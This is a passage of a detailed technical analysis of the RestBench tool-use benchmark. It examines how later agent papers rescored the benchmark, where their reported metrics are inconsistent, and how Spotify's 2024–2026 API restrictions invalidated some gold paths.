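The examples are the most troubling of these. In the code released the day after the paper, Song and colleagues give the planner a TMDB example about who wrote the screenplay for Martin Scorsese's most famous film. The solution is to search for Scorsese, get his film credits to find *Shutter Island*, and then look up the screenwriter. The RestBench question about the director of Leonardo DiCaprio's latest film takes the same steps, but starts with an actor and ends with a director. The Spotify examples are even closer to RestBench tasks, as described earlier.

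The experiments probably used these examples or similar ones, given the dates. The ReAct version may have kept the selector's own examples, but none of the Spotify ones creates a playlist. Song and colleagues don't say whether they gave ReAct anything to replace the planner's examples. If they didn't, some of RestGPT's lead may come from being given solutions to similar tasks.

The extra model output is less likely to explain the whole gap. Reflexion could attempt a task twice, which probably took more model outputs than RestGPT needed, but it completed 23 fewer TMDB tasks.

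A cleaner experiment would compare RestGPT with a version that makes both decisions in one prompt, where both versions get the same worked examples and write about the same amount of text before each call. It would also use more than one language model. Song and colleagues ran ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2 only with RestGPT, so they can't show that its lead over ReAct would hold on any of those models.

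The RestGPT paper concludes that "current LLMs are unable to simultaneously conduct planning, API understanding and selection", but its results contradict the word "unable". ReAct, running on text-davinci-003, had to do all three together and completed 44 TMDB tasks and 30 Spotify tasks.

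## How later studies reused and rescored RestBench

From 2024 on, other research groups used RestBench to test new methods with newer models. They report success rates on TMDB as high as 96%, compared with RestGPT's 75% in 2023. But several of the papers keep the original metric names while changing what the metrics measure, so the scores alone don't show how much the agents have improved.

### Six systems and their scores

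*Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConAgents, a system that divides the work among three agents. One plans the next call, another writes code to make it, and a third reviews the plan and the code and sends mistakes back. One worked example is the *Witcher* photo task, which RestGPT had failed by making up a show id. ConAgents searched for the show and got the id 71912, but left it out of the next request, which failed. The reviewing agent traced the error to the plan, although it called the missing value a person's id. The planner then added the show's id, and the next request returned the photo.

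In three other systems, the model writes Python programs that make the API calls. *Tool Learning in the Wild* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoTools, in which the model first turns each endpoint's documentation into a Python function and tests it. In *ToolCoder* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the model starts with an empty function for the user's request, writes the planned steps into it as comments, and then completes the code. In *CodeTool* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one step of code at a time and chooses between alternative steps.

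The last two systems train small open models. GOAT, by Min and colleagues, generates training tasks by making API calls first and then having a model write a request that those calls would answer. ToolMaster (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*) teaches a model to try out tools with test calls before it starts the task.

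The table gives each system's main RestBench scores, in percent. A dash means that the paper reports no such score.

| System | Model | TMDB success | Spotify success | TMDB path | Spotify path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConAgents | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.0 | 71.2 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| AutoTools | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| AutoTools | GPT-4 Turbo | 94.0 | – | 92.7 | – |
| ToolCoder | GPT-4o mini | 85.0 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
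| ToolCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 96.0 | – | 91.0 | – |
| CodeTool | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0 | – | – | – |
| GOAT | Llama2-13B | 7.0 | 28.1 | 13.0 | 28.1 |
| GOAT | Vicuna-13B | 17.0 | 29.8 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| ToolMaster | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| ToolMaster | Qwen3-8B | 82.0 | – | – | – |

The scores in these rows aren't directly comparable, partly because the papers gave their agents different numbers of endpoints to choose from. RestGPT's selector chose from all 54 TMDB endpoints or all 40 Spotify endpoints. Shi, Gao and colleagues gave their agents only the endpoints each task required plus ten random others, and Shi, Feng and colleagues gave theirs about 20 in total. A shorter list does make the tasks easier, since cutting it from 20 endpoints to 10 in the AutoTools experiments raised the success rate by two or three points.

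### What "success" and "correct path" came to mean

The differences in scoring matter more.

| Paper | "Success" | "Correct path" |
|---|---|---|
| RestGPT (2023) | A human judges that the result fulfils the request | The gold path appears in order within the run |
| ConAgents | The agent executes every gold tool correctly | F1 score between the tools called and the gold tools |
| AutoTools | The agent calls every gold tool correctly | Share of the gold tools that the agent called |
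| ToolCoder | Human judgement | Share of the gold tools that the agent called |
| CodeTool | Human judgement | Not reported |
| GOAT | Human judgement | The gold path appears in order within the run |
| ToolMaster | GPT-4o judges that the response solves the task | Not reported |

An F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's calls that are in the gold path, with recall $R$, the share of the gold path that the agent called:

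$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The "Love Mariah" task shows how far the definitions diverge. Its gold path searches for songs, gets the user's id, creates a playlist and adds the songs. Here are three constructed runs:

```
Run A: the right playlist, by a slightly different route
  GET /me
  GET /search
  POST /users/{user_id}/playlists
  GET /me/playlists                      (an unnecessary check)
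  POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks

Run B: the four gold calls in the gold order,
       but the search is for a different singer

Run C: the first three gold calls, then the agent stops
       and leaves the playlist empty
```

| Scoring rule | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold path in order (RestGPT, GOAT) | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| F1 (path in ConAgents) | 89% | 100% | 86% |
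| Share of gold tools called (path in AutoTools and ToolCoder) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| All gold tools called (success in ConAgents and AutoTools) | Success | Success | Failure |
| Human judgement of the result | Success | Failure | Failure |

Only the human judge distinguishes run A, which did what the user asked, from the other two. Run A's finished playlist has an F1 score just three points higher than run C's empty one, and run B gets full marks despite using the wrong singer. This calculation ignores the order of the calls because the ConAgents paper doesn't specify whether order counts. Both tool-based definitions of success require the agent to use the tools "correctly", but RestBench's gold paths contain no search words, so run B's mistake can't be detected by comparing it with them.

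Several papers also reran RestGPT itself, with these results:

| Paper | Model | TMDB success | TMDB path | Spotify success | Spotify path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT (2023) | text-davinci-003 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| ConAgents | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.0 | 69.2 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| AutoTools | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.0 | 77.5 | 64.9 | 73.9 |
| ToolCoder | GPT-4o mini | 83.0 | 49.0 | 61.4 | 57.9 |

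ToolCoder's rerun has the highest TMDB success rate of the four and by far the lowest path rate. The model, the scoring and sometimes the list of endpoints changed between papers, so a reader can't tell which caused a given difference.

#### Scores that don't fit their definitions

AutoTools has a success rate of 89% and a path rate of 84.71% on TMDB, which is inconsistent with the paper's own definitions. If the agent called every gold tool on 89 of the 100 tasks, then the path rate, which is the average share of gold tools called per task, must be at least 89%. Shi, Feng and colleagues don't comment on this.

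Every path rate in ToolCoder's main comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks, such as 83 of 100 on TMDB and 45 of 57 on Spotify, whereas an average of shares would usually include a fraction of a task. Ding and colleagues therefore probably marked each path as either right or wrong, which would make their metric closer to the original than their description suggests.

The ConAgents paper reports two Spotify success rates for the same system and model, 71.21% in one table and 71.43% in another. Neither corresponds to a whole number of the 57 tasks, though averaging over several runs could explain that. Three volunteers also rated a sample of 30 cases on a scale from 1 to 3, and their ratings show a smaller lead over RestGPT than the automatic scores do. ConAgents averaged 2.47 and RestGPT 2.35 for calling the TMDB tools in a correct logical order, while their automatic success rates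 were 79% and 65%.

### Several calls in one program

RestBench's dependent calls suit a program well because a variable can hold the value that one call returns and the next one needs. Ding and colleagues print ToolCoder's solution for counting Sofia Coppola's films. Stripped of its error handling, it does this:

```
people    = search_person("Sofia Coppola")
person_id = people["results"][0]["id"]
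credits   = get_person_movie_credits(person_id)
films     = [f for f in credits["crew"] if f["job"] == "Director"]
answer    = len(films)
```

In RestGPT, the model had to copy Coppola's id from one prompt's output into the next request. Here Python passes it on, so the model can't mistype it. As in RestGPT, code reads the full list of credits, so the model doesn't have to. A loop can repeat a call for each item in a list, where the model would otherwise have to decide on each call separately.

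A program written in advance is still a kind of offline plan and has some of the same weaknesses. The model writing it has to anticipate the structure of each response, which is feasible on RestBench because the documentation includes response schemas. It also has to decide how to choose among results before seeing them. The second line above takes the first person in the search results. If that were someone else with a similar name, the program would run normally but count the wrong person's films. Ding and colleagues concede that planning the whole solution at the start makes ToolCoder less flexible when conditions change during a task.

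Turning the documentation into functions is also harder when endpoints depend on one another. In AutoTools, the model tests each new function together with any earlier functions that supply its inputs. With this step, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced working functions for 38 of the 40 Spotify endpoints, compared with 17 without it. For TMDB, it produced working functions for all 54 endpoints with the step and 47 without it.

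#### ToolCoder's 87.72% on Spotify

ToolCoder's best-known RestBench result, shown in the paper's main table, is a success rate of 87.72% on Spotify with GPT-4o mini, or 50 of the 57 tasks. CodeAct, an earlier method in which the model writes short pieces of code as its actions, completed 41 tasks, or 71.93%. The paper's text gives ToolCoder's lead as 10.79%, but the table shows 15.79 points. The 95% interval for this difference is about 1 to 30 points, using the same kind of calculation as for the 2023 results, so ToolCoder is probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

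Part of ToolCoder's lead comes from saving functions that have run successfully and reusing them in later tasks, so its result on one task can depend on the tasks before it. Without these saved functions, it completed 45 Spotify tasks.

When a ToolCoder program fails, the model reads Python's error message, revises the code and runs it again, usually up to three times. Without this repair step, ToolCoder completed 42 Spotify tasks, and its success rate on TMDB fell from 85% to 75%, one point below Ding and colleagues' rerun of ReAct. Fixing errors therefore seems to matter at least as much as the program format.

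Running a repaired program from the start on a live Spotify account can repeat changes that the failed program already made, such as creating a playlist. None of the automatic definitions of success checks for repeated changes.

Writing programs did not save many model calls either. ToolCoder averaged 7.69 calls per TMDB question, against 7.78 for ReAct and 9.04 for RestGPT. (The table labels these as API calls and the text as calls to the language model. The second is more plausible, since the average gold path has only 2.3 API calls.)

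#### CodeTool's 92% on TMDB

CodeTool avoids committing to a complete program. At each step, the model writes several alternative pieces of code, and CodeTool scores each one on two things. The first score is 1 if the code runs successfully and 0 if it doesn't. The second estimates how likely the step is to lead to a solution:

$$R_{\text{latent}} = \alpha^{\,1 - LR} \cdot \beta^{\,\tau / L}$$

$LR$ is the share of the continuations from this step that solve the task, $\tau$ is their average number of steps, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $L$ are constants, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ no greater than 1. The score is therefore highest when most continuations succeed in few steps. Trying the continuations takes too long during a real task, so Lu, Ye and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the score. CodeTool adds the two scores and takes the step with the highest total. The language model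 can then read the actual response before it writes more code, which makes this online planning.

Lu, Ye and colleagues report a 92% success rate on TMDB with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the scoring model on tasks from another benchmark, ToolBench, and did not retrain it for TMDB, so the result is some evidence that the method works on unfamiliar endpoints.

The comparison with other systems is less reliable. CodeTool's closest rival in the table is ATC, a program-writing agent from the same group as AutoTools, with 89%. All five rival scores match scores in the AutoTools paper, where the 89% belongs to AutoTools itself. Lu, Ye and colleagues describe their success metric as human judgement, whereas the AutoTools scores record whether the agent called all the gold tools. If they took the rival scores from that paper, the table compares 92% as judged by humans with 89% as measured by tool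 matching. The gap is also only three tasks, which is well within the range of chance.

### Checking the answers on TMDB

Ding and colleagues added a third metric, Accuracy, for TMDB only. They ran the annotated solution paths to get a reference answer for each question, then checked whether the agent's answer agreed with it. The metric therefore relies on fixed answers, which RestBench's annotators had avoided.

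It also requires decisions that the annotations don't settle. The gold paths don't specify how to extract an answer from the last response, so the reference answer for Sofia Coppola's films depends on whether shorts and unreleased work count. The reference answer for today's most trending film would be out of date within a day or so unless Ding and colleagues reran the path with each test.

Even so, Accuracy turned up something that the other metrics had hidden. These are the TMDB scores, in percent, with GPT-4o mini:

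| Method | Success | Accuracy | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT | 83 | 33 | 49 |
| ReAct | 76 | 48 | 50 |
| CodeAct | 80 | 56 | 67 |
| ToolCoder | 85 | 78 | 83 |

RestGPT and ToolCoder differ by two tasks on success and 45 on accuracy. On at least 50 tasks, a human judge accepted RestGPT's result even though it didn't match the reference answer.

Outdated references can't explain most of this. ToolCoder running on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model specialised in code, matched 90 of the 100 answers. If Ding and colleagues used the same references throughout, at most 10 were impossible to match. A strict comparison might have rejected some correct answers because of their wording, but the judges probably also accepted many wrong answers that looked plausible, since checking how many films a director has made takes more work than reading a confident sentence about it. The people who judged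 the 2023 runs may have been stricter, but the RestGPT paper doesn't include the information needed to tell.

### Small models trained to make the calls

The GOAT results are much lower than the others, but they come from models that could do almost nothing on RestBench without training. Llama2-13B completed 0 TMDB tasks and 2 Spotify tasks before training, and 7 and 16 afterwards. Vicuna-13B completed none on either service before training and 17 on each afterwards. Min and colleagues generated the training examples, 8,570 for TMDB and 924 for Spotify, from the documentation of the same two services, so the results measure how well a model can specialise in endpoints it has seen.

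Min and colleagues also tested the effect of making the calls before writing the request. Llama2-13B completed 16 Spotify tasks after training on data made this way, and 10 after training on data for which a model wrote the requests first and then worked out the calls. They argue that writing the requests first mostly produces easy examples, because a model can only write correct calls for requests it already knows how to handle.

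GOAT is the only one of the six studies that kept both original metrics, so its attempt to reproduce an earlier result is more informative. Min and colleagues ran the released RestGPT code with Vicuna-13B, and it completed one TMDB task and no Spotify tasks. The 2023 paper had reported success rates of 9% on TMDB and 12.7% on Spotify.

ToolMaster's models trained on ToolBench but not on TMDB. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on TMDB from 69% to 86%, and Qwen3-8B's from 79% to 82%. Fine-tuning the same two models on successful examples from a larger model, without the trial calls, lowered their scores to 65% and 70%. Gao and colleagues suggest that trying out tools teaches a model things it can apply to unfamiliar tools, while imitation makes it dependent on the tools in the examples.

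GPT-4o scored 80% in the same comparison without extra training, but it also judged the answers, including its own. RestBench's original Δ Solution Length metric would have counted ToolMaster's trial calls as extra calls, but Gao and colleagues do not report it.

### Live calls and missing Spotify scores

The papers say surprisingly little about where their RestBench requests went.

| System | How the RestBench calls ran, according to the paper | Spotify scores |
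|---|---|---|
| ConAgents | Requests to the services' own servers | Yes |
| AutoTools | Main text doesn't specify | With GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| ToolCoder | Printed code calls the live TMDB address | With GPT-4o mini only |
| CodeTool | Main text doesn't specify | No |
| GOAT | Real calls for the training data; main text doesn't specify for the tests | Yes |
| ToolMaster | Main text doesn't specify | No |

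None of the studies describes a simulated version of TMDB or Spotify in its main text. CodeTool and ToolMaster did use stored responses for their other tests, on StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench that caches responses because many of the original services had stopped working. Lu, Ye and colleagues found that some requests failed because the cache held no matching response, and they cut the test set from 765 tasks to 580.

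Neither CodeTool nor ToolMaster explains in its main text why it leaves out Spotify. Both methods would be awkward to run on a real account. CodeTool has to execute alternative steps to see which work, so if two candidate steps each created a playlist, the user would end up with both. ToolMaster's trial calls could change an account before the task began, and Gao and colleagues warn that their method may be unsafe with tools that modify data.

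As a result, most of the evidence from newer models is about looking up films. The strongest model with a Spotify score in these six papers is GPT-4o mini, which failed 7 of the 57 tasks with ToolCoder. The newest paper with TMDB scores dates from January 2026, and the strongest general-purpose model it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. None of the six tested a 2026 frontier model, so it's unclear from their scores whether current models have saturated RestBench.

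## What changed in the Spotify and TMDB services, and what that did to the tasks

RestBench's tasks run on live services, which have changed since 2023, but the gold paths apparently have not. This kind of change in a service's data, endpoints, response fields or access rules is called service drift. In the most serious case, in February 2026, Spotify blocked newly created apps from using two of the four endpoints in the "Love Mariah" path. An agent using such an app can still make the playlist, but only by a route that doesn't match the gold path.

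As of April 2025, Song and colleagues had last updated the RestGPT repository on 7 June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. *RestGPT by Yifan-Song793*, an undated page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, lists the project as inactive. The published annotations therefore probably predate every Spotify change described below.

### What each kind of change breaks

| What changes | Example | What stops working |
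|---|---|---|
| Data | Leonardo DiCaprio makes another film | A stored answer, but not the path |
| Endpoints | Spotify removes a call that creates playlists | The gold path, and any agent that relies on the old call |
| Response fields | Spotify stops returning a song's popularity | Code that reads the field, and questions that depend on it |
| Limits | Spotify allows fewer results per search | Some requests, and sometimes the expected number of calls |
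| Access rules | Spotify requires a Premium subscription | The tester's ability to run the task at all |
| Language models | OpenAI withdraws text-davinci-003 | Exact repetition of the 2023 experiments |

Replacing a language model isn't service drift, but it also makes old and new scores harder to compare.

Of these changes, only the removal of an endpoint makes a gold path look invalid. If Spotify keeps the endpoint but stops returning the information a question needs, the path still looks valid, but following it no longer answers the question.

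### New answers from TMDB

In 2023, RestGPT correctly named Martin Scorsese as the director of DiCaprio's latest film. That answer went out of date in 2025, when Paul Thomas Anderson's *One Battle After Another* came out, starring DiCaprio. The task still takes the same three calls. Only the film's id in the last call has changed, and the gold path leaves that id blank, so the path is still correct.

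RestGPT's count of 14 Sofia Coppola films already included *Priscilla*, so the film's release later in 2023 did not change that total. But a judge who counted only released feature films would have had to change the answer from seven to eight.

Song and colleagues chose to annotate paths because of changes like these. The TMDB endpoints that can be checked still exist. For example, *τ-Rec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that recommend films, collected films released in 2025 and 2026 through TMDB's public API, starting with GET /discover/movie. RestGPT used the same endpoint in 2023 to look for Steven Spielberg's war films.

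That is still a small part of RestBench's 54 TMDB endpoints. Someone would have to compare all 54, including their response fields, with TMDB's current specification to rule out smaller changes.

### Spotify's restrictions from 2024 to 2026

To use Spotify's API, a developer registers an app and gets a Client ID, which identifies the app in its requests. New apps start in Development Mode, a restricted tier for experiments and personal projects. Developers can apply for extended access, also called Extended Quota Mode, which Spotify grants to some apps after a review.

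#### November 2024

On 27 November 2024, Spotify closed several parts of its API to new apps. According to Spotify's *Introducing some changes to our Web API* (2024), these included recommendations, related artists, audio features, audio analysis, featured playlists and the playlists in a category. New apps also lost access to 30-second previews in some responses and to playlists made by Spotify's algorithms or editors.

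Apps that already had extended access and relied on these functions kept them. Existing Development Mode apps lost them unless the developer had a pending request for extended access.

This matters for RestBench because its Spotify endpoints include recommendations. Spotify now labels *Get Recommendations* "Deprecated" on its reference page, and the announcement offers no replacement. An agent with a new app could try to put together recommendations from search results, but it can't follow a gold path that contains the closed endpoint.

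RestBench originally had no impossible tasks, because the annotators started from working endpoints. Spotify's changes may have made some tasks impossible. The best response to such a task is to tell the user that the service no longer supports the request, but a judge following the original definition of success would probably mark that response as a failure.

#### The 2025 criteria for extended access

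In April 2025, Spotify announced stricter criteria for extended access to its Web API, effective 15 May. Spotify's *Updating the Criteria for Web API Extended Access* (2025) reserves this access for apps with "established, scalable, and impactful use cases" that promote artists and help listeners discover creators. Developers who already had extended access could keep it if they were using it and complied with Spotify's terms.

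Spotify estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of developers, since most had never needed extended access. It also reported that more than 95% of the applications it received failed to meet basic security, privacy and licensing standards.

The new criteria did not remove any endpoints, but they made it harder for a research group to get an exemption from the other restrictions. Developers on Spotify's forum complain that an app now needs 250,000 monthly users to qualify. That number isn't in the April announcement, but a benchmark with a few test accounts would still be a poor fit for the criteria listed there.

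#### February 2026

Spotify announced the largest set of changes on 6 February 2026. In Spotify's *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026), the company explains that automation and AI have changed how people use developer access and the risks it creates. The new rules applied to Development Mode apps created from 11 February:

- The app's owner must have a Premium subscription.
- Each developer can have only one Client ID.
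- Each app can have at most five authorised users.
- The app can use only a smaller set of endpoints.

Spotify's *Web API Changelog* (2026) for February marks 40 endpoints as removed and seven as added. (RestBench also happens to use 40 Spotify endpoints, but the two lists overlap only in part.) The removals fall into five groups:

| Removed endpoints | Number | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, removing, following and checking items | 21 | Three endpoints under /me/library |
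| Reading and changing the contents of a playlist | 4 | The same methods, with /items in place of /tracks |
| Fetching several items by id in one request | 7 | One request for each item |
| Creating a playlist with a user id in the address | 1 | POST /me/playlists |
| Browse categories, new releases, artists' top tracks, markets, and other users' profiles and playlists | 7 | None |

Some replacements also require different values. The old calls for saving songs took ids, but PUT /me/library takes Spotify URIs, which put the item type before the id, as in "spotify:track:" followed by the song's id. An agent that sent the correct song id without this prefix would be using the new endpoint incorrectly.

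Spotify also cut the maximum number of results per search from 50 to 10, and the default from 20 to 5.

#### Changes that Spotify reversed or relaxed

Spotify soon reversed some of these changes. According to the March 2026 edition of its *Web API Changelog*, it restored the external_ids field, which contains identifiers from outside Spotify, to songs and albums. The February changelog had listed the field as removed.

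In July, Spotify raised the limit on Client IDs from one to 25 per developer, according to that month's *Web API Changelog*. It also began counting Development Mode usage by developer account, so creating more apps doesn't give a developer a larger quota.

### Which apps the new rules cover

Spotify's pages conflict on when the February endpoint changes apply to older apps. Its migration guide, *February 2026 Web API Dev Mode Changes* (2026), gives 9 March 2026 as the date for moving existing Development Mode apps to the new restrictions. Spotify later edited the guide to mention the higher Client ID limit in July, but did not change this date.

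On 9 March, however, Spotify added a notice to its original announcement, postponing the endpoint changes for existing apps. The Premium requirement, the cap on users and the limit on Client IDs are still going ahead. In a forum post, Spotify confirmed the postponement and added that apps created since 11 February remain under the new rules.

The two notices are more specific than the guide and correct its timetable, so the postponement should take precedence over the guide's dates. Neither notice gives a new date, and none of the developer announcements listed on Spotify's *Community* page up to August 2026 has one in its title. The notices mention only "endpoint access changes", so it is unclear whether older apps also keep the old response fields and search limits.

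| App | 2023 playlist endpoints | Functions closed in November 2024 | Premium for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended access, already relying on those functions in November 2024 | Available | Available | Not required |
| Development Mode, created before 11 February 2026 | Available for now | Closed, with an exception for requests pending in 2024 | Required |
| Development Mode, created since then | Removed | Closed | Required |

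Two research groups could therefore run the same code with the same model on the same day and get different scores because one had registered its app earlier. Anyone publishing new Spotify results should report the app's access mode and creation date along with the model.

If the app owner's Premium subscription lapses, the app stops working until the owner renews it, and every Spotify task fails regardless of the model. Spotify clarified on its forum that other authorised test accounts don't need Premium. RestBench's volume and skip tasks still require it, however.

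The five-user limit makes it harder to run many tasks in parallel on clean accounts. Apps that already had more than five users can keep them, but can't add more until they are back under the limit.

### "Love Mariah" after February 2026

For a new Development Mode app, the path annotated in 2023 now looks like this:

```
Gold path from 2023                        New Development Mode app

1. GET /search                             available
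2. GET /me                                 available, but unnecessary
3. POST /users/{user_id}/playlists         removed
4. POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks    removed
```

A route that works is:

```
1. GET /search
     returns:      songs, each with an id

2. POST /me/playlists
     returns:      an empty playlist, with its id

3. POST /playlists/{id}/items
     from call 1:  the ids of three songs
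     from call 2:  the playlist's id
```

The new route, POST /me/playlists, makes the task easier because it creates a playlist for the current user, so the agent no longer has to find a user id. The agent can also create the playlist before searching for the songs, because only the last call depends on earlier results.

The original scoring rule compares the run with the 2023 path. Consider three constructed runs with a new app:

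- The direct run uses the three calls above.
- The obsolete run makes the four calls in the gold path, and Spotify rejects the last two.
- The recovered run starts with the old calls but switches to the corresponding new one after each rejection, for six calls in total.

| Run | Playlist created? | Correct path? | Calls beyond the gold path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | No | −1 |
| Obsolete | No | Yes, if rejected calls count | Not counted |
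| Recovered | Yes | Yes, if rejected calls count | +2 |

The direct run is the best of the three, but it is the only one that can't pass the path test. The other two may pass, because the rule leaves open how to treat rejected calls.

An offline planner could easily produce the obsolete run, since it writes all four calls before Spotify rejects any of them. An online agent would be less likely to, because the failed third call would leave it without an id for the new playlist. It would have to invent an id or use another playlist's id in the fourth call.

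The direct run also scores badly under the definitions that later studies adopted. It uses one of the four gold endpoints, so its path score is 25% if the metric is the share of gold tools called, and about 29% under F1. The finished playlist would also count as a failure under the success metrics in the ConAgents and AutoTools papers.

The "Summertime Sadness" task has a smaller version of the same problem. An agent can still get the user's playlists and search for the song, but it now has to add the song through /items instead of /tracks. If the gold path ends with /tracks, as RestGPT's run did, a successful run would be marked incorrect for that difference alone.

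### Tasks that still work

Setting the volume to 60 and skipping to the next track takes the same two calls as in 2023, PUT /me/player/volume and POST /me/player/next. Spotify lists both as still available, along with GET /me/player/currently-playing, which returns the current song. These tasks can keep their original paths, even with a new app.

Some tasks in which one call depends on the result of another also still work. To queue the last song on *The Dark Side of the Moon*, an agent can still search for the album, list its tracks and add the last one. Whether a task still works depends on the endpoints it uses, not on its difficulty.

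The August 2023 paper shows runs for four Spotify instructions. With a new Development Mode app, the two playlist tasks need different API calls, while the volume task and the question about the current song don't. These four examples are a poor sample of the 57 test tasks, and the share of gold paths that Spotify's changes have broken is unknown.

To count them, a script would have to compare each gold call with Spotify's list of removed endpoints. It would have to match the HTTP method as well as the address, because Spotify removed PUT /me/tracks and DELETE /me/tracks but kept GET /me/tracks. It would also have to treat {playlist_id} and {id} as the same placeholder. The count should include the functions closed in November 2024, which are not among the 40 removals of February 2026.

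Deleting the broken tasks would change what the benchmark measures. Spotify replaced the endpoints for writing to playlists but kept its player controls, so a larger share of the remaining tasks would probably be ones like changing the volume, where no call depends on another.

### Agents with an old specification

If RestGPT's selector gets its list of endpoints from a 2023 OpenAPI file, the list includes the old playlist endpoints and doesn't show that they have stopped working for new apps.

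RestGPT's prompts make this harder to overcome. Song and colleagues instruct the selector not to use any API missing from the list and forbid the caller to make up APIs that aren't in the plan. These rules make sense as protection against invented endpoints, but with an outdated file they also stop the model from using POST /me/playlists, even if it learned about that endpoint during training.

RestGPT can choose another endpoint when a call leaves a sub-task unfinished. In the "Love Mariah" run, it called GET /me and then moved on to the call that creates a playlist. This worked because the list included an endpoint that could complete the sub-task. If the old file has no other endpoint for creating playlists, the selector has no alternative to choose.

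A developer who updates the specification file would also need to update the released prompts. These steer the model towards the old way of creating a playlist, which uses a call that the new specification no longer contains.

#### Code for fields that have disappeared

An outdated response schema can mislead the parser even when the endpoint still works. Spotify no longer returns popularity for songs, albums or artists to apps under the new rules. Suppose the user wants the most popular of several songs, and the model writes code from a schema that still includes this field:

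```
Constructed example: choose the most popular song

Version A
  max(songs, key=lambda song: song['popularity'])
  result:  an error, because the field is missing

Version B
  max(songs, key=lambda song: song.get('popularity', 0))
  result:  the first song in the list
```

Version A raises an error, so RestGPT has the model read the response directly. The information is still missing, but the model may detect the problem. Version B treats every song as having a popularity of 0 and returns the first one without an error. It is therefore more likely to give the user a wrong answer, although its code looks more careful.

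Spotify also renamed the field for a playlist's contents from "tracks" to "items", so old code looks for them under the wrong name. The parser's prompt forbids fields that aren't in the schema, so the model shouldn't use "items" until someone adds it to the schema.

Spotify also now returns a playlist's contents only if the user owns the playlist or collaborates on it. For other playlists, the "items" field is missing. Spotify's migration guide includes sample code that counts a playlist's songs and returns 0 if the field is missing. A comment in the code explains that the field can be missing for playlists the user doesn't own. An agent that used the code without the comment could report that a playlist was empty when it had songs.

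#### Lower limits

The new search limit can also invalidate requests in old traces. In the June 2023 version of "Love Mariah", which didn't specify a number of songs, Song and colleagues show RestGPT requesting 20 search results. A search now returns at most 10, so RestGPT would need a second request to collect 20. The extra search is allowed under the path rule, but it would worsen the agent's Δ Solution Length.

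The RestBench version of the task needs only three songs, so the new default of five results is enough. In other searches, the correct result may come sixth or later. An agent that relied on the default would have found it in 2023 but would miss it now, even though it makes the search that the gold path requires.

A developer who runs many tests may also reach the usage quota. Since July 2026, Spotify has included the reason "QUOTA_EXCEEDED" in the resulting 429 error. RestGPT's caller can correct a bad parameter after reading an error message, but changing parameters won't restore the quota. Testers should repeat such runs later instead of counting them as model failures.

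### Models that are no longer available

Even with an older Spotify app, researchers can't repeat the original RestGPT experiment exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003. A new run has to use another model, so a difference in score could come from the model, from changes in the services, such as the new, easier route for "Love Mariah", or from both.

Open models avoid part of this problem because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them, but using the same model doesn't guarantee the same result. The 2023 experiments included two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. When Min and colleagues reran the released code with Vicuna in 2025, they could not reproduce the original scores on either service. Spotify's February 2026 changes came later, so they can't explain the failure.

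Researchers can compare methods more fairly by rerunning them all within a short period with the same current model, app and specification. Drift would still have some effect, because an agent that can read new documentation might recover from a removed endpoint, while one with old examples in its prompt would keep trying it. But that difference would at least come from the agents themselves.

### Ways to repair the tasks

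#### Annotating the paths again

The most direct repair is to replace the gold paths that no longer work. For "Love Mariah", this would mean dropping GET /me and replacing the two removed endpoints. The scorer would also need to keep the old path for apps that can still use it, so each path should have a date and a list of the apps it applies to.

Even with new paths, new scores would not be directly comparable with those from 2023. "Love Mariah" was one of only nine Spotify tasks with four calls, and a new app can now complete it in three. If other long tasks have also become shorter, an agent could score higher on the revised benchmark without being any better at long chains.

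The annotators would also have to keep up with Spotify's reversals. One developer wrote on Spotify's forum that they spent two weeks adapting an app to the February changes and released the update the night before Spotify postponed them. A benchmark team that had revised every path for 9 March would also have made its revisions too early.

*RealClawBench* (2026) instead replaces old tasks with new ones. It builds tasks from records of real sessions between developers and an AI agent, so the process can be repeated on later records. In one test, cleaning and filtering reduced 11,638 sessions that involved tools to 3,505. Of these, 512 were suitable for automatic scoring, and 34 were kept as final tasks.

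The 512 cases were 14.6% of the cleaned set, compared with 12.9% for an earlier period, so the process worked about as well on new data. But the final tasks were only about 0.3% of the original sessions. The approach also requires real sessions, which RestBench never had because its creators wrote the instructions themselves. And since the tasks change each time, a lower score could mean the new ones are harder.

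#### Keeping the specification fixed

Another option is to publish a dated OpenAPI file with matching gold paths, and test only whether a system selects the right endpoints. Pesl and colleagues used RestBench this way. They split the OpenAPI documents into searchable pieces, retrieved those that seemed relevant to each request, and compared the endpoints they found with the annotated ones. This required no calls to Spotify or TMDB, so changes to the live services could not affect their results.

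This preserves a useful part of the benchmark and is easy to repeat. It can't test whether a model would send the right values, understand the response or recover from an error. A system could select all four of the 2023 endpoints for "Love Mariah" and get a perfect score without being able to create the playlist through a new app.

The live service can change even when the specification file stays the same, so researchers running tests with real calls would need a specification from the same date as the service. They could also give an agent the old file to find out how well it handles outdated documentation, but they should report that as a separate test.

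#### Storing the data

Researchers could store a copy of the TMDB data that the tasks need. *τ-Rec* built a fixed catalogue of 153 films by searching TMDB for recent films, requesting details such as cast, running time and streaming services, and converting the records to a standard format. It removed films with missing information so that a program could check each recommendation against the user's requirements.

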